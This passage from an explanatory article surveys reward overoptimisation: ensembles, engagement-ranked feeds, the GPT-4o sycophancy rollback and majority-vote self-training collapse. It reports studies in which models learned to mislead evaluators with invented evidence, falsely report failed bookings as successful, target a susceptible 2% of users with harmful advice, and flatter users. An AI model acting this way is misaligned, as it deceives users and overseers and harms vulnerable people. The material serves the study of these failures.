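These results make it very unlikely that the gain grows as fast as √M. They are much weaker evidence on whether it follows √(ln M) or plain ln M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Plain ln M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were clean. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL distance at which it occurs, so the rule about squaring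 the data rests on the theory. The gold rewards the researchers inspected did not follow a bell curve very closely, yet the law still fitted, which suggests that it does not depend heavily on the assumption that they do.

### A gold reward that is itself a model

Both studies measure the gap between a small model and a large one. Neither measures the gap between the large model and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. People who compare responses may also choose one that only looks right. In earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Training on users' ratings has the same problem on a larger scale.

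On the sponge riddle, the gold reward rose when the selected response changed from the right answer to a wrong one. With n = 30,000, the response with the top proxy score was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". One riddle does not invalidate an average over many prompts, but if careful people judged the responses, the peak could come earlier than the measured one.

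Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that evaluating with a gold model can understate overoptimisation. They trained language models with reward models built from real human preferences, then evaluated the results with two larger models. One was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and the other was a general language model that was not. Overoptimisation appeared greater under the second evaluator. The first probably shared some of the reward models' errors, and agreement between indicators that share errors is weak evidence.

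Ordinary accuracy tests did not expose those errors either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of the same size for each task, and all 25 did about equally well on held-out human comparisons. Yet two models that differed in the random seed used in pretraining chose a different best response from the same 16 more than half the time. They also disagreed more as a language model was trained to score well on one of them.

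### Ensembles and pessimism

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any response that they score differently. Suppose that four of five models score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, while all five score a rival response at 0.5. The first response has the higher average, 1 to 0.5. A pessimistic developer could instead use the lowest score, which is −3 for the first response, or subtract half the variance from the average, which gives −1. The rival scores 0.5 under both rules, so either would select it.

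In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with five proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than single proxies. When a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters, the advantage was up to about 75%. Neither pessimistic rule overoptimised, but plain averaging still did when the labels were noisy.

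In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, the researchers needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. In a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by single reward models beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five raised this to 87.3% if the members shared their original language training, and to 90% if each had been trained from scratch with its own random seed. But every member made some of the same errors, and no rule for combining their scores helps when they all agree. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of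 answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that this limit is general. As a developer averages more independently trained reward models, the result approaches that of training on the average of all such models, and the difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models averaged. The policy ends up as good as one trained on the gold reward if the models' errors cancel out, but optimised for the bias if they share one.

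The pessimistic rules also embody assumptions about the errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula,

adjusted reward = −β ln(average of e^(−score/β))

where a smaller β means more pessimism. A very large β gives the plain average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The right amount of pessimism thus depends on the shape of the uncertainty, which a handful of models can hardly reveal. With five members, the estimate of the variance alone has a typical error of 71%.

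Another approach builds pessimism into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly took the responses that the reward model scored highest in a batch and adjusted it to score them lower, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons, so that scores stayed high only where the comparisons supported them. In best-of-n sampling, this raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved a long way from its starting point. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the comparison data, so it offers less protection against unfamiliar responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more conservative training on a fixed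 dataset leads to more reward hacking when the model later continues learning from new responses.

Ensembles and pessimism use the comparisons already collected. A developer can also pause training periodically, have people compare the model's current responses, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a run of total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward, if a and b stay the same and the distances of the rounds add up. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Fresh comparisons can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, such as the bias towards lists, if the raters notice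 it.

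## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and approval

Many deployed systems learn from their users instead of paid raters, so their proxy is user behaviour. A social media feed learns from clicks and replies, and a chatbot can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the system is supposed to serve. But people click on things they would rather not have seen, and they approve of answers that are flattering or whose mistakes are well hidden.

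### How predicted clicks become a feed

A feed has far more recent posts to choose from than a user will read. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it or engage with it in some other way. The platform typically multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

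Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An angry tweet about an election has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and appears above the photo. The numbers are invented, but any formula of this kind gives a thank-you reply the same weight as an insult.

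Attention is close to the goal of a platform that sells advertising, but its users' engagement is a proxy for what they would choose to see if asked.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the reader feel and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking comparisons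 afterwards.

Someone who follows angry accounts will have an angry feed under any ranking. The chronological feed already reflects the user's choice of accounts, so a difference between the two feeds comes from the ranking.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
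| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of the ratings for chronological tweets. If those ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68% of the chronological ones, and an effect of 0.06 would make it more welcome than 52% of them.

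Readers of the ranked feed felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether people come back.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users reported almost no gain overall and a loss on political tweets, which is proxy divergence for that part of the feed. A dashboard of replies and minutes would have shown only the improvement. A user survey could also have missed the loss if it had reported one average for all tweets, because that average was slightly positive.

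What people say they want is an imperfect measure too. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. People saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. Many tweets had tied scores, and when the researchers broke the ties by favouring less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

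The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit measured their reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on how users felt about the other party over periods of up to three months.

### How a ranking changes the clicks it learns from

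A feed is trained on the behaviour of people it has already influenced. If the ranking gives angry tweets more readers, the people who write them get more replies and retweets, and some learn to write more angry tweets. Readers also follow accounts the ranking has shown them. They can reply only to tweets they see, so the next batch of training data contains many reactions to angry tweets and few to tweets that were ranked low. That data gives a model good evidence that angry tweets attract replies, but little evidence about how readers would respond to other tweets.

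This is partly the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since authors adapt to the ranking for their own benefit. They can do so without understanding the formula, by learning from the reply count under each tweet.

The loop also makes the damage harder to measure, because even a chronological feed contains accounts that users found through the ranking and tweets by people who have learned what spreads. Milli and colleagues note that the long-run effect on content may therefore be larger than the one they measured. Switching off the ranking for a few thousand users would not reveal the full effect, because those users would still read what everybody else had learned to write. The strength of the loop remains uncertain, since the audit covered one moment and could not follow its participants over time.

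### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, after the company began to train on thumbs-up ratings. These ratings seem a better sign of value than clicks because users give them on purpose. The change came with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

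OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined newer data, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

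A small change in the reward weights can make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward carries 40% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.78, and training makes honesty more likely. At 45%, the flattering answer wins by 0.79 to 0.775, and training makes flattery more likely.

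Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The results were good, but the test had the same flaw as the new reward, because both measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will also get them in a test, regardless of how good its advice is, so testing more users would not have corrected the misleading result.

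The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, also generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but none of the checks OpenAI required for release tested for sycophancy. The safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. These checks did not reward flattery, but a model could become more flattering without losing points on them. A developer can fix this omission by adding a test, as OpenAI has since promised to do, but must supplement an A/B test based on approval with a different kind of evidence.

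Only the expert testers noticed anything. These experienced staff talk with each new model at length and compare its behaviour with OpenAI's published principles, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not trained the model to please them, so their unease was a rough independent check on its behaviour. The company weighed their concerns against the good numbers and released the model.

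The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of the candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had called HH too sycophantic, and management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement.

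After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. The figures OpenAI used to approve the release did not show the divergence, but it became obvious soon after hundreds of millions of people got access. A milder divergence might have lasted much longer. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had problems with sycophancy too.

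*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That will help only if OpenAI can measure satisfaction without relying on return visits, because people came back more often to the HH version.

### Why people approve of bad advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced afterward that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who compared the two chatbots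 by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in Science under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In disputes where a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The human rate for these disputes is zero because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. The experiments measured what participants intended to do about their conflicts, not what they did.

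### Evaluators who share the proxy's errors

OpenAI's testers could sense flattery by talking with the model. Mistakes in a long argument or a computer program are harder to spot, so even a careful evaluator may make the same errors as the proxy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by separating three rewards that people often treat as one: correctness, which is the goal; the approval of a human evaluator with limited time; and the automatic score used in training, which imitates that approval.

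If evaluators trust answers that quote statistics, a reward model trained on their judgments will probably score such answers highly, and training a chatbot on those scores will produce more of them. People who later check the chatbot will trust the statistics too, so their approval will seem to confirm the score.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained it once with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and once with a more general one built from users' preferences on a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained another model of the same size to write programs and rewarded it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs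 from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
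| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs themselves had become more convincing. With the specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

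The evaluators were no less careful with the trained models' work. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes defended one choice and ended up supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator rejected it after it failed the first test.

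When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, their outputs were correct more often, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the evaluators had limited time. People with more time would catch more errors, and the benchmark's correct answers came from several readers with no time limit. But developers who glance at a few outputs before a release are in much the same position as the evaluators. Software that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at identifying bad programs from these models, although it was almost perfect with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

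### Training that singles out a susceptible few

A chatbot that remembers its users can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot on the highest-rated ones as good examples and the lowest-rated ones as bad examples.

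Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had already been through safety training. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Admitting the error got poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

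The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from the notes about each user and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. It did this even when the notes did not call those users gullible.

A simple example shows why training finds such a policy and why averages hide it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Harmful encouragement gets a reward of 1 from them and 0 from everyone else, and sensible advice gets the reverse. Always giving sensible advice yields an average reward of 0.98. Giving harmful encouragement to only the susceptible users raises the average to 1, a small change that hides the harm to those users. Someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

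Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed even when every user was susceptible, and with 2% susceptible they matched the original chatbot's. Mixing safety data into training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone checking the scratchpad for openly malicious plans would have found few.

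No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so we cannot infer from the results how often deployed chatbots do this. The results show that training can lead a chatbot to exploit a small group if the group exists and the chatbot can identify it. Training on paid raters' scores is safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score it.

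### How much sycophancy comes from approval

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models already showed most of their sycophancy before they were trained on human preferences, which many researchers had assumed was the cause. The models' developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model learns first from an enormous body of text, then from example answers to instructions, and then from human preferences. After the second stage, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

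This weakens the claim that approval creates sycophancy, but it does not rule out that the thumbs reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The preference data in these models was not live feedback from ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI saw sycophancy increase after adding such feedback. The example answers used in the second stage also often come from older chatbots, so some of the sycophancy at that stage may come from those chatbots' own approval training. One of the largest late increases in Yang and colleagues' data, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

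Part of the confusion is that "sycophancy" refers to several behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models and separated how firmly a model held an answer from how far a user's claim moved it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. The right answer's lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio, is ln 8, or about 2.1. If a user's claim reduces the lead by 3, the model switches to the wrong answer. A model that starts at 98% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6, so the same reduction would not change its answer.

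Measured this way, every model deferred to claims in a prompt even before any instruction or preference training, and it deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving way in conversation came mainly from post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models with only basic text training mostly kept their answers, while every fully or partly post-trained version gave way more often. If the user also named another answer, most of the post-trained versions abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model weighing evidence would give up its low-confidence answers first.

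### What approval still measures

Users' reactions carry useful information. OpenAI still calls the thumbs signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Ignoring approval would leave developers to decide what is good for people. Someone who has had a terrible day may be right to want reassurance. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that affirming general requests for advice is not always harmful, and that their human comparison reflects American norms.

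*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimising for approval makes a model more sycophantic and when it makes it less so. Before training, a model might agree with a user's false belief 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, ideal training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), which raises the rate to 54%. If corrections score one point more, the rate falls to 14%. Rewarding agreement does much less harm to a model that is already confident of the facts. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, the rate would rise to 2.7%.

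Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the size of the majority in each comparison as well as how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose a reward model learns from ten equally common pairs, each with an agreeing answer and a correction. In nine pairs, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. In the tenth, where the error is glaring, only 1% do. The reward model fits the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, which are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average even though agreement wins nine pairs out of ten.

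Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing users' mistakes. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts but reduced it on the others, so optimising approval made the model more truthful on most questions of this kind.

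The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. Applying the penalty requires software that detects agreement, including agreement implied through framing or selective emphasis. Once a model is trained against that detector, the detector becomes a proxy too, and the model can avoid the penalty by agreeing in ways the detector misses.

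## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Approval may be misplaced, but it comes from someone other than the chatbot. Some researchers have trained language models on a reward that comes entirely from the model's own answers. In mathematics, a developer normally gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches a known solution and 0 for any other. Known solutions are expensive to produce, and for unsolved problems nobody has them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced them with the model's own most frequent answer, in a loop of four steps:

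1. Take 16 questions and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. For each question, find the final answer that appears most often.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer, and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model so that the rewarded solutions become more likely, then repeat with new questions.

This is called a majority-vote reward, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half.

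The method can work because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 independent attempts is right about 87% of the time, so training the model to match the majority improves it. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse.

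Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition questions. With two of the training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as a copy trained on the true answers, roughly double its accuracy before training. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

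### Collapse onto one answer

The reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy on the test questions collapsed. The model had started to write an almost random string of text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. It later did the same on one of the other problem sets after more than two passes through the data.

The training procedure worked as designed. If every solution to every question ends in the same answer, every solution agrees with the vote and earns the maximum reward of 1. A policy that tries to solve hard problems will usually earn less, because its attempts sometimes disagree.

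*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 g of water. At training step 846, the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose (0.2 moles at 342 g per mole), but then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts had also ended in 0. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. The model could still do the science, at least on these two questions, but the reward depended only on whether the final answers matched.

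Anyone who read a few of these solutions would have noticed the problem. The KL distance was also a warning sign in the DAPO run, where it rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. A developer can track it without knowing any true answers, and a sudden jump is a good reason to pause training and read some solutions. But the distance also grows when a model is improving, so a fixed alarm level would be hard to choose. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a distance of 0.057 after 600 steps in a run that stayed healthy, and only about twice that in one that collapsed.

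A slower decline is harder to see. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, the majority-vote reward kept rising even as it became less accurate and test scores fell. The model's answers became less varied, but that also happens in successful training. The researchers tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and varied four training settings. Nearly every combination eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps.

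Divergence can also appear as a plateau in accuracy. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 competition questions without their answers. The share of attempts that agreed with the vote rose much faster than in a run with true answers. Accuracy levelled off at about step 125, soon after that share reached its ceiling. The model ended well above its starting accuracy, so a before-and-after comparison would have looked like a success even though the later steps had not improved accuracy.

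Rewards for confidence have similar problems. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word are from being equal. With only two possible words, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The score has no upper limit, so the model can always raise it by becoming more certain. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, self-certainty training collapsed for every model and subject, while majority-vote training gave lasting gains only for a model specialised in mathematics.

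How a model collapses depends on how the reward measures confidence. He et al. found that rewarding the raw probability of a solution tends to produce very short ones, which makes sense because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word often leads the model to pad its solutions with repetition, which is easy to predict.

### What happens to a single question

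Say that a model answers a question wrongly in one particular way with probability 0.5, gives the right answer with probability 0.4, and gives some other answer with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each answer earn the probability that another attempt would agree with it, instead of all or nothing. The common wrong answer then earns 0.5, the right one 0.4 and the other 0.1. The average reward, S, is the sum of the squared shares:

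S = 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42

Training increases the share of answers that earn more than average and reduces the rest. In an idealised version that Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse, each share p changes at the rate

p(p − S)

The wrong answer's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, while the right answer's shrinks at 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and the other's shrinks at 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032. The right answer loses share slowly at first because its reward is only just below average, but it loses share faster as the wrong answer spreads and raises the average.

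| Time (arbitrary units) | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the right answer had started at 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.4, the same equation would have raised the right answer to 0.99, with the same rewards. The reward record for this question therefore cannot show whether the model has learned the right answer or lost it.

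Average accuracy can hide the loss too. For example, a model might start training with a 50% chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of 30 others. Its average accuracy would rise from 47% to about 70% by the end, but it would almost never give the right answer to those 30 questions. Even a perfect checker that picked the best of many attempts at them would rarely find a right one.

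Real training on single questions mostly follows this pattern. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for low uncertainty. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Checking the rewards against the true answers can still be misleading if the accuracy is averaged over all attempts. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 6 of 32 attempts, the right answer gets 2, and the other 24 attempts are scattered wrong answers, those 24 correctly get a reward of 0. This makes the rewards 75% accurate, even though every rewarded attempt is wrong. In an audit of training on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, *TRUER* (2026) found that rewarded wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors late in training, while overall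 reward accuracy stayed high.

Voting can sometimes select a correct minority answer if it uses more than the number of attempts that gave each answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also uses the similarity of the reasoning and the model's confidence in each attempt, and calculates when a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group. This helps if correct answers have more similar reasoning or higher confidence than wrong ones, but a consistent misconception can also produce similar reasoning and high confidence.

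### Keeping other answers alive

Another remedy is exploration, a term added to the reward or the training objective to keep the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang calculated how much exploration a single question needs. In their simplest case, exploration pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often, and a coefficient c sets how strongly.

The model always ends up committed to one answer if c is below 1/n, and always ends up giving every answer equally often if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). Between these limits, the result depends on the starting point. With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer starts at 20% and the other nine are equally common, a c above 0.18 prevents commitment. If the leading answer starts at 40%, c has to exceed 0.27. Preventing commitment therefore takes less exploration early in training, before one answer has pulled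 ahead.

Developers often add a bonus for rare answers. If all but one of a group of G attempts give the same answer, each attempt in the majority earns a vote reward of 1 and the lone attempt earns 0. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the lone attempt gets c·ln(G − 1) more bonus than each of the others. It earns more in total if c is greater than 1/ln(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

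Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66–79% of the eligible problems by step 200. A bonus with c = 0.6 reduced that share to 2% or less.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The bonus prevented collapse when the researchers added it before this division. The same bonus failed when they added it afterward, because at that point it needs to be two to three times as large.

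| Measure | Before training | Vote reward only | Vote reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 attempts is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Attempt picked by a separate scoring model is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved many right answers but eliminated nearly all the improvement in single attempts. When a separate model chose among 32 attempts, the untrained model did better than either trained one. But the problems were deliberately hard for this method, and the test used only one family of models.

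Exploration that treats all answers alike also cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. In the three-answer example, the shares change smoothly, so the right answer's share would have to equal the wrong one's before it could exceed it. But two answers with equal shares get identical rewards and identical exploration, so they would stay equal. This kind of exploration can narrow the gap, but reversing the order requires a training signal that depends on whether an answer is right, such as the result from a program that checks it.

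This proof covers a single question in isolation. A real model answers every question with the same parameters, so training on one question also changes its answers to others.

### How training on wrong votes can still help

Training a model with majority-vote rewards can correct some of its wrong majority answers as well as strengthen its leading ones. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard problems that were not used in training. The untrained model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

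A training step combines the adjustments from a batch of questions, 256 in this case. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a question's own adjustment usually accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the adjustments from other questions outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

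To measure the damage from wrong votes, the researchers compared each update with the one that true answers would have produced from the same solutions. An update is a long list of changes, one for each parameter, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow. They split the vote's arrow into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × true-answer update + sideways part

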